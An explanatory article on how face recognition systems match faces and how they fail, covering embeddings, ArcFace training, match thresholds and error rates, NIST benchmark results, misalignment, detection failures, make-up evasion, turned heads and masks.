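# Face recognition systems: how they fail under natural variation and adversarial attack

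## How a face recognition system decides that two photos match

Face recognition software works out whose face appears in an image, or whether two images show the same face. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search for suspects among millions of stored photographs. The field began in the 1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the firm Panoramic Research had people mark facial landmarks on photographs by hand and a computer compare about twenty distances, such as the width of the mouth. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) traces today's methods to 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. The network handled changes in lighting, angle and expression much better than earlier software did. Over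 the next decade, most suppliers replaced their hand-designed features with neural networks.

A face recognition network turns each face image into a list of numbers called an embedding, or a "template" in many sources. The system treats two images as the same person when their embeddings are close enough. At an automatic border gate, for example, it compares the embedding of a live photo of the traveller with that of the passport photo. Anything that moves an embedding can therefore cause an error, including a turned head, a scarf, a low-quality camera, twenty years of ageing, or changes an attacker has chosen because they move the embedding furthest.

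### From two photos to two embeddings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition software. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, NIST scientist Grother (2026) divides the process into detection, feature extraction and comparison.

The first step is detection, in which a program searches each photo for a face and draws a box around it. If it finds no face, the comparison ends. An alignment step then locates points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the face so that these points fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which a two-dimensional geometric transformation lines up the eyes and corrects for the size and tilt of the head.

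The software next crops the face and shrinks it to the size that the network accepts. The National Academies give 112 × 112 pixels as a typical size and 256 × 256 as a larger one. A 112 × 112 image has 12,544 pixels, compared with twelve million in a 3,000 × 4,000 phone photo. Skin pores and single hairs disappear at that size, and small moles and scars often do too. Forensic examiners, who compare faces by eye, value those details because a mark visible in one photo and absent from the other can rule a person out.

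The small image then passes through a deep convolutional neural network. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer in weighted sums and applies a non-linear function to the results. The first layers pick out coarse patterns, and the outputs of later layers look less and less like a face. The final output is the embedding, a vector that often contains 512 numbers. No single number represents the length of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, point out that the network blends all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, into one vector, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which cues produced a match.

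Both photos go through the same network. The passport photo is the reference, and in many systems the operator computes its embedding in advance and stores it, a step called enrolment. Grother also shows two optional checks on the live photo. One checks image quality and can prompt a retake, and the other checks for signs of an attack.

### How training shapes the embedding

Developers train the network on photos labelled by person, covering tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They repeatedly adjust the network's weights to lower the value of a loss function, a formula whose value is high when the network does badly.

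One early choice was the triplet loss of FaceNet, a Google system from 2015. It uses three photos at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and trains the network to place the matching pair closer together than a non-matching pair by a set distance. Kim and colleagues explain that most randomly chosen triplets are too easy to teach the network much, so developers had to search for hard ones. A later family of methods avoids this search by giving each person in the training set a reference vector. The best known is ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019. The National Academies call it the field's "go to" approach.

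In ArcFace each person's reference vector acts as a centre around which that person's photos should gather. The method rescales the embeddings and the centres to length 1. All of them then lie on the surface of a sphere (in 512 dimensions, but the picture of an ordinary globe does no harm), and the only thing that distinguishes two of them is the angle between them. For a single training photo the loss is:

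L = −log( A / (A + B) )

A = exp( s · cos(θ + m) )

B = Σⱼ exp( s · cos θⱼ )

Here θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the centre of the person it shows, and θⱼ is the angle between the same embedding and the centre of another person, j. Σⱼ sums the terms for all the other people in the training set, and exp is the exponential function. The scale s, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, multiplies the cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, because their exponentials would otherwise be too similar to tell apart. The margin m is 0.5 radians (about 28.6 degrees) in their standard setting. The fraction A / (A + B) behaves like the probability that the network assigns to the right person, and L falls to zero as that fraction approaches 1. The developer averages L over a batch of photos and adjusts the network and the centres together.

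The margin appears only in A, the term for the right person, and has the same effect as moving the photo 28.6 degrees further from its own centre. Suppose a photo lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the only other one. With no margin, L is about two trillionths, so training effectively stops for that photo. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 68.6, barely less than 70, and L is about 0.22. Training then keeps pulling the photo towards its own centre and away from the other until the gap between the two angles is comfortably wider than the margin. Each person's photos therefore form a tight cluster, with empty space between clusters.

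After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps the network. The traveller at the gate was almost certainly not in the training set, and does not need to have been, because a network that has learned to place each person's photos close together for a great many people usually does the same for someone new.

A face recognition system reliably places photos of the same person close together only when they resemble the photos it trained on. The loss is calculated only on the training photos. If most of them show sharp, well-lit, uncovered faces, training does little to determine where the system should place a face 24 pixels wide or one behind a scarf. Such a photo can land far from the same person's other photos or, less obviously, close to an equally bad photo of somebody else. Developers deliberately include variation in pose, lighting, age and covering, so how well the system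 handles such photos depends on how much of its training set resembles them. But the National Academies note that developers rarely train on images from the place where the system will run.

### The similarity score and the threshold

In the last step, many systems compute the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

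This example uses invented embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. The passport photo gives (2, 1, 2) and the live photo gives (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each vector has length 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1. The similarity score is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. The table adds three more cases in which a different person, or the same person in a different state, stands at the gate with that passport.

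| Live photo | Embedding | Similarity score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, facing the camera | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | match | match |
| Owner, in deep shadow | (6, 3, −2) | 0.52 | match | no match (wrong) |
| Owner's cousin | (2, −3, 6) | 0.62 | match (wrong) | no match |
| Stranger | (1, −2, 2) | 0.44 | no match | no match |

The system declares a match when the score is at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, the gate opens for the owner in both good and bad light, but also for the cousin. At 0.70, the gate stays closed for the cousin, but also for the owner in bad light. No threshold can admit the owner in both kinds of light and keep the cousin out, because the cousin scores higher than the owner does in bad light.

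Two rates measure these errors over many comparisons. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that score below it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) sets out how raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, and, if raised far enough, drives them towards zero and 100% respectively. One rate therefore means little without the other. NIST compares algorithms by fixing the FMR, often at one in a million, and reporting each algorithm's resulting FNMR.

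Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and Grother describes this choice as a policy decision. A phone maker may want false matches to be very rare and accept that owners sometimes have to try again. Apple, whose figures Grother cites, puts the chance of a false match on Face ID at about one in a million, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

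Raw scores from different products do not share a scale. Grother ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave a score of 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but it failed because about one in 500 comparisons between different people would score as high. With another algorithm from 2014, nearly half of such comparisons would score as high as the two Lennon photos. Some organisations still run old software, which Grother lists as a risk.

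The same threshold produces different false match rates for different groups of people. In Grother's figures for one algorithm, with the threshold fixed for a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000, the rate among men aged 20 to 35 was about one in 24,000 when both men were born in Eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 when both were born in West Africa. The reported rate depends heavily on which pairs of people the tester includes.

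### One comparison or a whole database

So far the system has performed verification, a one-to-one comparison to check whether someone is who they claim to be. In identification, the operator tries to find out who someone is by comparing one image, the probe, with every image in a stored collection, the gallery.

Sometimes the person is certain to be in the gallery, and the system only has to rank the entries. Kim and colleagues call this closed retrieval. In an open search, the person may not be in the gallery, as most passers-by are not on a police watchlist, and the system should then return no candidates. Open search has two error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people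 who are in the gallery that fail to return them. As in verification, raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. A larger gallery also creates more chances of a false match.

FNIR also depends on how many candidates on the list are examined. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) writes it as FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people enrolled, R is the number of candidates examined, and T is the threshold. NIST uses the term "identification" when T is above zero and "investigation" when T is zero.

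Grother illustrates the practical difference between those two modes with a search whose eight best candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the first candidate, and it would usually return nobody if the person searched for were not in the gallery. In investigation mode, it returns all eight whatever their scores, even when the right person is not in the gallery, so the software's false alarm rate in that mode is 100%. A person must then look through the list and decide whether any candidate is a match.

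The choice of mode also affects published accuracy figures. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023, searching 12 million mugshots, returned the correct entry 99.9% of the time. That figure covers only people who were in the database and were photographed under nearly ideal conditions. It doesn't measure how often the same software would return a similar-looking stranger when the person in the photo was not in the database.

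### Accuracy in 2026

The best algorithms now make very few errors on good photos. The table gives one-to-one results from NIST's ongoing evaluation, taken from the October 19 summary in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) by Neurotechnology, which competes in the evaluation. The median covers one algorithm from each developer with a result in that row.

| Photos compared | FMR fixed at | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
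|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The rows differ mainly in how the photos were taken. Visa photos and mugshots follow a formal standard for frontal portraits. At the border, an officer points a webcam at a cooperative traveller, often in a hurry and sometimes against a bright background. A kiosk takes photos unsupervised, and many of the faces tilt downwards or run off the edge of the frame. If 100,000 genuine travellers passed through gates in a day, about 140 would be sent to an officer at the best visa-to-border rate, and more than 3,000 at the best kiosk rate.

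The kiosk figure is the least settled of the four. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers NIST's updates of October 6 and November 6, agrees with the other three best results but puts the kiosk leader at 3.72% at an FMR of one in a million. Two months earlier, Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) listed a newcomer, Sparktex International, at 0.53%, with the rest of the field between 3.7% and 4%. That result does not appear among the November leaders. Until someone explains the discrepancy, "between 3% and 4%" is the safer reading.

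Search accuracy also depends on the photo. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that the French company Idemia's newest algorithm missed 0.13% of people when searching with border photos against visa photos, at an FPIR of 0.3%. It missed 4.74% with kiosk photos and 7.50% when matching faces in profile against frontal mugshots. For a gallery of 12 million mugshots, the article gives miss rates of 1.11% at an FPIR of 0.1% and 0.05% with no stated FPIR, and does not explain the difference. These may be among the last results on the old test images, because NIST closed the one-to-many evaluation to new entries on October 30. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules* reported that it would reopen on November 30 with new datasets.

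Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions within which recognition is expected to work. Its dimensions include pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression, distortion, closed eyes and anything that covers the face. For pose, he gives narrow limits of 8 degrees for tilting the head towards a shoulder and 5 degrees for turning it sideways or nodding.

Good algorithms often succeed well outside those limits. Grother enrolled his own portrait from 2004 in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, for a photo in heavy shadow, one with his head pitched by 55 degrees and one in full profile. A few photos were too hard. For one, no algorithm listed him among the first 50 candidates, and for another, only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. The demonstration used only one man's photos,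 which he picked himself, and did not test searches for people missing from the gallery. Still, it helps to show what the limits mean. An operator can count on the result within them, but success beyond them depends on the algorithm, the photo and some luck.

According to Grother, a face recognition search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, the new image lies within the envelope, and nobody has manipulated it. He doesn't specify the maximum age of the photo, writing only "X years", and he adds caveats about twins, covered faces, attacks and demographic differences. He attributes the remaining errors to very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and facial injury.

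### The vocabulary of attacks

In an evasion attack, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, a person tries to keep the similarity score against their own stored photo below the threshold so that the system does not find them. In an impersonation attack, a person tries to push the score against somebody else's photo above the threshold. Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to move the embedding into one particular region, whereas evasion only requires moving it out of one.

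In a presentation attack, an attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the system in place of the camera's output. Both can use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered or designed to make the network err, sometimes through changes too faint for a person to notice.

How well an attacker can design an adversarial example depends on what they know about the network. Attackers with white-box access have the network itself, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Attackers with black-box access cannot see inside it. Many of them build the example on a different network that they control and hope it also fools the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

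## Finding and aligning the face

Most face detectors today are neural networks. They scan a photo for regions that might contain a face and give each one a confidence score. For each region that scores above a set level, the detector outputs a box around the face and usually the positions of five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Researchers often prepare their photos with MTCNN, which passes candidate regions through three small networks in turn, or RetinaFace, which finds faces and landmarks in a single pass.

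A detector can miss a face, or find it but misplace the landmarks. Misplaced landmarks are harder to notice because the system still produces an embedding and a similarity score.

### How the software straightens a face

The standard positions for the five landmarks come from a template. In a common one of 112 × 112 pixels, the eyes lie about 35 pixels apart. A point at (u, v) in the photo moves to (u′, v′) in the crop:

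u′ = s · (u cos φ − v sin φ) + a

v′ = s · (u sin φ + v cos φ) + b

Here φ is the angle of rotation, s is the change of scale, and a and b are the horizontal and vertical shifts. The software finds the four values that bring the landmarks as close as possible to the template, then applies them to every pixel.

An error of one pixel matters much more on a small face. If a simple system aligns only the eyes, and they are 70 pixels apart, placing one eye a pixel too low tilts the crop by 0.8 degrees. On a face 16 pixels wide, the eyes are about 7 pixels apart, and the same error tilts the crop by 8 degrees. Fitting to five landmarks reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, but landmarks are also harder to locate on a small or blurred face.

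The tilt changes the embedding because the network trained on aligned faces and learned to interpret patterns partly by where they appear in the crop. Kim, Su and colleagues (2024), in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, measured how much a network can depend on alignment. They trained one on aligned faces and tested it on IJB-C, a collection of photos and video frames of 3,531 people. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the FNMR was 7.8% with aligned images and 78.4% when they resized the detector's box to 112 × 112 pixels without aligning the face.

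Their remedy is to leave the image unaligned and give the network the landmark positions as extra input. The network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should give to every other. Some earlier versions adjusted that weight according to the distance and direction between two patches. The new version also uses the patches' positions relative to the eyes, nose and mouth. Its FNMR on the unaligned images was 8.2%. The method still needs a landmark detector, but it tolerates the detector's mistakes better than alignment does, because often only some of the five points are wrong, whereas an alignment based on them moves every pixel.

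The gain on difficult photos was much smaller. On TinyFace, a test set of faces that average 20 by 16 pixels, a larger version of the network put the right person first in 75.8% of searches, compared with 74.8% without the change. Skipping alignment on good photos is an extreme test, and most errors on tiny faces evidently have causes other than poor alignment. Even so, *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) adopts the method for a system that identifies people from a distance, and *SapiensID* (2025) proposes a network that needs no alignment.

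### Training on misaligned faces

Developers can also keep the alignment step and train the network to cope with its errors. Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues (*ARoFace*, 2024) treat misalignment as a form of image degradation, like blur or low resolution. They slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled test faces that were already aligned. Networks coped well with these changes in high-quality photos, but in low-quality ones the share of genuine pairs they accepted fell by more than half at an FMR of one in 100,000.

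The obvious response is to add random misalignments to the training photos. When Saadabadi and colleagues tried this, results improved on TinyFace but fell sharply on IJB-C and its predecessor IJB-B, which mix good and poor images. ARoFace instead searches for the misalignments that the network currently handles worst. It trains the network to minimise the average, over all training photos x, of:

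L(x) + max L(Tθ(x))

L is the ordinary training loss, such as ArcFace's. Tθ(x) is the photo x after a rotation, two shifts and a change of scale, and θ is the four numbers that specify these changes. The maximum is over all permitted values of θ.

For each photo, the program starts with a small random misalignment, described by four numbers, and calculates how the loss would change if each number changed slightly. It moves each number a step in the direction that raises the loss, and can repeat this several times. Then it trains the network on the original and the misaligned copy together. Attackers use much the same search to make adversarial examples.

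The search needs a limit, or it could push the face out of the frame. Researchers often limit how much an attack changes the pixel values, but shifting a photo by one pixel can change thousands of values while the photo looks the same. Saadabadi and colleagues therefore cap the total distance that the five landmarks move. They also vary the step size at random so that the network sees many different misalignments.

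The table gives the FNMR on IJB-C at an FMR of one in 10,000. AdaFace, a later loss function than ArcFace, adapts the margin to the quality of each image.

| Training method | Original alignment | Disturbed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 3.2% | 31.1% |
| ArcFace with ARoFace | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| AdaFace | 2.9% | 80.9% |
| AdaFace with ARoFace | 2.9% | 35.5% |

ARoFace cut errors on disturbed images by at least half without reducing accuracy on the originals, but errors were still many times more common than on well-aligned images. AdaFace did much worse than ArcFace when the alignment was off, even though it was designed with poor images in mind.

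On TinyFace, where the misalignments are real, ARoFace helped weaker networks more. With a small training set, it raised the share of searches that put the right person first from 54.5% to 65.3%. Changes of scale helped most when each type of misalignment was tried separately. With the largest training set, of about 12 million images, the share rose from 72.3% to 74.0%. A few results got worse. With the largest set, the share of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-B fell from 47.5% to 44.8% at the strictest threshold, an FMR of one in a million.

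### When the software finds no face

Many accuracy tests use faces that are already cropped, so they cannot measure how often detection fails. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 open models on cropped faces. It also used the images to test commercial services from Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), iFLYTEK and Tencent, which had to find the faces themselves.

The benchmark has 30 kinds of change. Twenty corrupt the image, through effects such as fog, blur, noise, JPEG compression and patches that hide part of the face. The other ten alter the person's appearance, for example by ageing the face, turning the head, or adding glasses or make-up. Each kind has five levels of severity, for 150 conditions in total. The patches cover between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the level. Kang and colleagues used software to apply the changes to three public collections of faces,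 because real examples of rare conditions are hard to gather. They checked the simulated ageing against real photos of older people, and four models scored between 96% and 97% on both the simulated and the real photos.

Kang and colleagues report results for the commercial services on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photos with 6,000 standard pairs. The services rejected none of the unaltered photos and correctly judged between 98.0% and 99.8% of pairs as the same person or different people. They often rejected corrupted photos because they detected no face. Kang and colleagues therefore report the rejection rate, the accuracy on accepted images, and the accuracy over all images, which counts every rejection as an error.

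| Service | Corruption | Rejected | Accuracy, accepted images | Accuracy, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | Gaussian noise | 90.0% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| iFLYTEK | Gaussian noise | 71.8% | 91.7% | 25.9% |
| Tencent | Gaussian noise | 48.9% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| Aliyun | Average | 35.3% | 94.5% | 64.3% |
| iFLYTEK | Average | 25.7% | 93.3% | 69.7% |
| Tencent | Average | 19.9% | 96.7% | 78.6% |

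Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel and makes the image grainy. Aliyun was the most accurate of the three on the noisy images it accepted, at 99.2%, which was almost as high as its accuracy on clean ones. But it rejected about 90% of noisy images. The ones it accepted were probably the easiest, since a face that a detector can still find tends to be one that a network can still recognise. Over all images, including those it rejected, Aliyun came last. A supplier could raise its accuracy on accepted images just by making its detector more selective.

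Aliyun's average accuracy on accepted images, 94.5%, includes a zero for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Aliyun rejected every image with this noise, and Kang and colleagues entered its accuracy as zero. Without that entry, the average would be 99.2%.

Half of the LFW pairs show two different people, so guessing would score about 50% over all images. Tencent scored close to that, at 49.1%, because it gave no answer for the noisy images it rejected. It was right about nearly every one it accepted. At the highest severity, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is far grainier than an ordinary daylight photo. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often these services fail in normal use, but better evidence of which conditions cause trouble.

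Fog led to rejection rates of 7% to 44%, and patches over the face led to rates of 30% to 40%. JPEG compression and pixelation led to rates below 1%. Changes in appearance led to no rejections, and average accuracy on those images stayed between 94% and 97%. The 19 open models, which did not have to find the face, averaged between 85% and 95% accuracy on the corrupted images. Much of the commercial services' loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from failures to detect the face.

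The pattern differs between products, so an operator can't assume that one supplier's detector will have the same weak points as another's. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) compared detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Noise was among the hardest corruptions for Microsoft's detector, while Google's handled it better, perhaps because Google cleaned up the images first. Zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a lens zooms during an exposure, was particularly hard for the detectors on two of the datasets, but in OODFace it led to rejection rates of less than 3%.

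### Who bears the failure

When a door or border gate fails to detect a face, the person in front of the camera notices at once and can try again or look for a member of staff. For some people this happens repeatedly. Face Equality International's *Facial recognition and the facial difference community* reports a survey from late 2024 of people with facial differences, such as birthmarks or asymmetry. Among those who had tried passport e-gates, 12% said the gates never worked for them and only 27% said they always did. For banking and similar secure apps, the figures were 14% and 21%. One person could not get back into their account until their bank's head office switched off face recognition. Another, with permanent swelling around one eye, had been told by e-gates and photo booths to open their eyes.

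The survey does not separate faces the software failed to find from faces it failed to match. It also has no comparison group of other travellers, and people who had trouble may have been more likely to respond. But individual accounts elsewhere are consistent with its findings. In October 2025, Futurism's *DMV’s AI System Says Woman Doesn’t Have a Human Face* described WIRED's interviews with about half a dozen people with visible differences, whose problems ranged from selfie filters to face checks in banking apps.

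When police use a street camera to look for wanted people, a missed face sets back their search and may leave the wanted person free to harm others. The system doesn't compute an embedding or run a search for a face it hasn't detected, so it raises no alert, and the person it missed has no reason to complain. The operator therefore can't learn the miss rate from alerts or complaints and has to measure it, for instance by sending volunteers whose photos are on the watchlist past the camera and counting how many the system finds.

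The same rejection can be harmless in one setting and serious in another. If an impostor stands at a locked door and the software finds no face, the door stays shut, which is the right outcome even though OODFace would count it as an error. If a street camera's software finds no face, a wanted person can walk by unnoticed. An operator can lower the detector's confidence threshold to catch more faces, but the detector will then also pass on more bad crops and some things that aren't faces.

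### Make-up meant to defeat detectors

The best-known attempt to hide from face detectors is Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle*, a 2010 master's project that used bold make-up and hairstyles to defeat the Viola-Jones detector, then in wide use. That detector looked for typical patterns of light and dark, such as dark areas around the eyes, and a region had to pass about 20 to 25 stages of scoring to count as a face. Harvey's designs reversed the expected light and dark areas. He tested five looks against four versions of the detector, and they prevented detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. He used still photos with lighting and poses much like those of a passport photo, and he warns that other lighting would change the results.

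Harvey's first five looks no longer work. According to him, security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and he has advised against using these looks since 2016. In 2020 he designed two new looks to break up the geometry of the face for neural networks, but his published table of results covers only the first five.

Some people still recommend drawing on the face to avoid recognition. In October 2026 the Indian actor Richa Chadha suggested that protesters add an extra eye or a pair of lips. There is little evidence that this would hide a face from a current detector. In OODFace, the three commercial services accepted every photo with digitally added make-up, including a heavy smoky-eye style, and judged at least 96.6% of them correctly. But those were cosmetic styles, not designed to conceal a face. The Indian Express' *Can makeup beat facial recognition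 tech?* points out that make-up may change the embedding enough to prevent a match even when the detector finds the face.

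## Turned heads and covered faces

A photo can pass detection and still show only part of the face. A head turned far enough to the side hides one eye and one cheek, and a surgical mask hides the nose, mouth and chin. The network still computes a complete embedding from such a photo, so whatever replaces the missing parts in the crop, such as background, an ear or blue cloth, affects the embedding too. The missing features make it harder to match two photos of the same person. The replacement can also cause a false match between two strangers in blue masks, because the masks make their photos more alike.

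### How a turned head moves the embedding

Tilting the head towards a shoulder (roll) rotates the face within the plane of the photo, and alignment largely undoes it. Turning the head sideways (yaw) or nodding (pitch) rotates the face in depth, which shifting, rotating and rescaling a flat image can't reverse.

Yaw makes the face narrower in the image but no shorter. The distance between the eyes shrinks roughly with the cosine of the angle, to 71% of its frontal value at 45 degrees and to half at 60 degrees. Alignment scales width and height together, so it can't move all five landmarks to their standard positions. The software uses the closest fit, which leaves the eyes too close together and the tip of the nose off to one side. At 90 degrees, one eye and one corner of the mouth are hidden, and the landmark detector must estimate their positions.

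When a head turns, background fills the part of the crop where the far cheek would be in a frontal photo. The crop may also contain an ear and the outline of the nose, which a frontal photo barely shows. Up to a point this does little harm, because faces are roughly symmetrical and the near half shows much of what the far half would have. But a full profile has few visible features in common with a frontal photo, so matching the two depends on whether the network trained on enough people photographed from both angles to learn which profiles go with which frontal views.

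### Error rates for turned heads

The best-known public test for turned heads is Celebrities in Frontal-Profile, a collection of photos of 500 people that Soumyadip Sengupta and colleagues released in 2016. Human volunteers and a deep network of the time did about equally well at judging whether two frontal photos showed the same person. When one of the photos was in profile, the volunteers judged 94.6% of pairs correctly and the network 84.9%. ArcFace later reached about 98% on these frontal-profile pairs.

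That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Half the pairs show different people, and the test counts false matches and missed matches equally, so a network can score 98% while wrongly matching one pair of strangers in 50. A border gate may need to keep that rate to one in a million. NIST made the same criticism of Labeled Faces in the Wild, calling it an easy task because it measures accuracy at very high false match rates.

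Results on portraits are also a poor guide to which network will do best on harder photos. *Robust Face Recognition Under Challenging Conditions* (2025) compared four open networks on five public collections, including one that pairs photos taken at different angles. FaceNet and ArcFace were the most accurate on frontal, well-lit faces, but SFace did better on low-quality surveillance images.

NIST's one-to-one evaluation has a stricter pose test, which compares visa photos with border photos only when their yaw differs by at least 45 degrees. The table gives the FNMR at an FMR of one in a million, from Neurotechnology's October 2026 summary.

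| Algorithm | All visa and border pairs | Yaw differs by 45 degrees or more |
|---|---|---|
| Best competitor | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| Neurotechnology | 0.19% | 0.96% |
| Median | 0.78% | 3.85% |

Turning the head less than doubled the error rate for the best algorithm, but raised it about fivefold for Neurotechnology's own entry and for the median. Two algorithms that are almost equally good on ordinary border photos can therefore differ by a factor of four on turned heads. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026) reports a similar gap for an algorithm from the US company ROC, which ranked fourth on mugshots but 14th in the 45-degree test.

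These figures probably overstate how accurate a system would be in normal use. Neurotechnology says the pairs of different people in this test also differ by at least 45 degrees in head angle, so the threshold that gives an FMR of one in a million is suited to turned heads. But an operator normally sets one threshold for everybody.

To test recognition of full profiles, NIST searches galleries of frontal mugshots with side-view photos. Police took the side views in the same sessions and with the same equipment as frontal mugshots, so lighting and camera quality are good and the angle is the main difficulty. A few algorithms submitted in 2018 came close to the accuracy that the best algorithms of about 2010 had reached with frontal photos. NIST called recognition across a 90-degree change of viewpoint a long-sought milestone. But frontal error rates had fallen about a hundredfold since 2010,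 so the best profile searches still failed perhaps a hundred times as often as the best frontal ones.

Idemia's 2026 miss rate for profile photos was 7.50%, or about one person in 13. A low similarity score between a profile and a frontal photo is therefore weak evidence that they show different people. NIST warns that face recognition algorithms are not built to rule people out, since a poor image of the right person can score as low as an image of someone else.

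A few profile photos can also raise miss rates when they get into a gallery by mistake. NIST (2021) removed images that did not belong in its frontal mugshot sets, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, and the miss rates of all algorithms fell. After an earlier, similar correction that also removed mislabelled entries, one NEC algorithm's miss rate in a gallery of 12 million people fell from 0.31% to 0.13%, which means that more than half of its apparent failures came from faults in the database.

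Grother's searches for his own face fit these rates. With about 15 algorithms from around 2023, he succeeded at yaws of 50 and 60 degrees, and in 2026 he succeeded at 90. If a leading algorithm finds about 12 people in 13 from a profile photo, one man's success is to be expected, and we can learn little from it about the people the algorithm misses.

Limiting yaw to 5 degrees in a standard portrait makes sense even though a search has succeeded at 90. A passport photo may serve as the reference for ten years, in comparisons with photos that the issuing office can't control. If the reference is frontal, a turned head in the live photo is the only pose problem the system has to overcome.

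### Why turned heads cause false matches

Grother reports that the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) both rise with yaw. The rise in the FMR is more surprising, since hiding half of a face might be expected to lower all scores, including those between strangers. If it did, false matches would become rarer, and an operator could lower the threshold for turned heads to recover the lost genuine matches. When both rates rise, moving the threshold in either direction makes one of them even worse.

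A likely cause is that the embedding keeps some trace of the pose. In an invented example where each embedding has three numbers, the first two depend on the person and the third on how far the head is turned. When Ana and Ben face the camera, her embedding is (5, 0, 0) and his is (0, 5, 0). When they turn their heads, the embeddings become (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3). Every vector has length 5, so the similarity score is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by 25.

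| Photos compared | Ana with Ana | Ana with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both facing the camera | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One facing, one turned | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Both turned | 1.00 | 0.36 |

When Ana and Ben both turn their heads, their images score 0.36, although the numbers that depend on the person have nothing in common. A system with a threshold of 0.30 would declare them a match.

Training should remove this third number. But if few training photos show profiles, training does little to stop the network from encoding the pose, and profiles of different people can end up close together.

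In the example, the false match occurs only when both heads are turned. A frontal reference photo prevents it, which is another argument for strict portrait rules. In real networks, a single turned head may also cause false matches, for instance if badly placed landmarks push many different faces towards the same region. Masks are a better test of the idea, because NIST tested pairs of photos with a mask in one and pairs with masks in both.

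### What a mask does

A mask can cause errors at every step before the comparison. The detector may find no face. If it finds one, it must estimate the positions of the nose and both corners of the mouth, which are three of the five landmarks, and a bad estimate misaligns the eyes as well. The crop then contains a large patch of cloth in place of the lower face the network was trained on, and the cloth's colour and edges affect the embedding.

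NIST studied the effect of masks on face recognition in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made them common among travellers. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. They used software to draw masks on border photos and compared these with unmasked photos from visa and other immigration applications, using 6.2 million images of a million people in all. Drawing the masks let them change one mask property at a time, such as height or colour, on the same faces.

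At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Many others did far worse, and some that failed to match less than 1% of uncovered faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. In two examples from a set of NIST slides (2020), a typical mask raised one algorithm's failure rate from 0.4% to 2.4% and another's from 1% to 43%.

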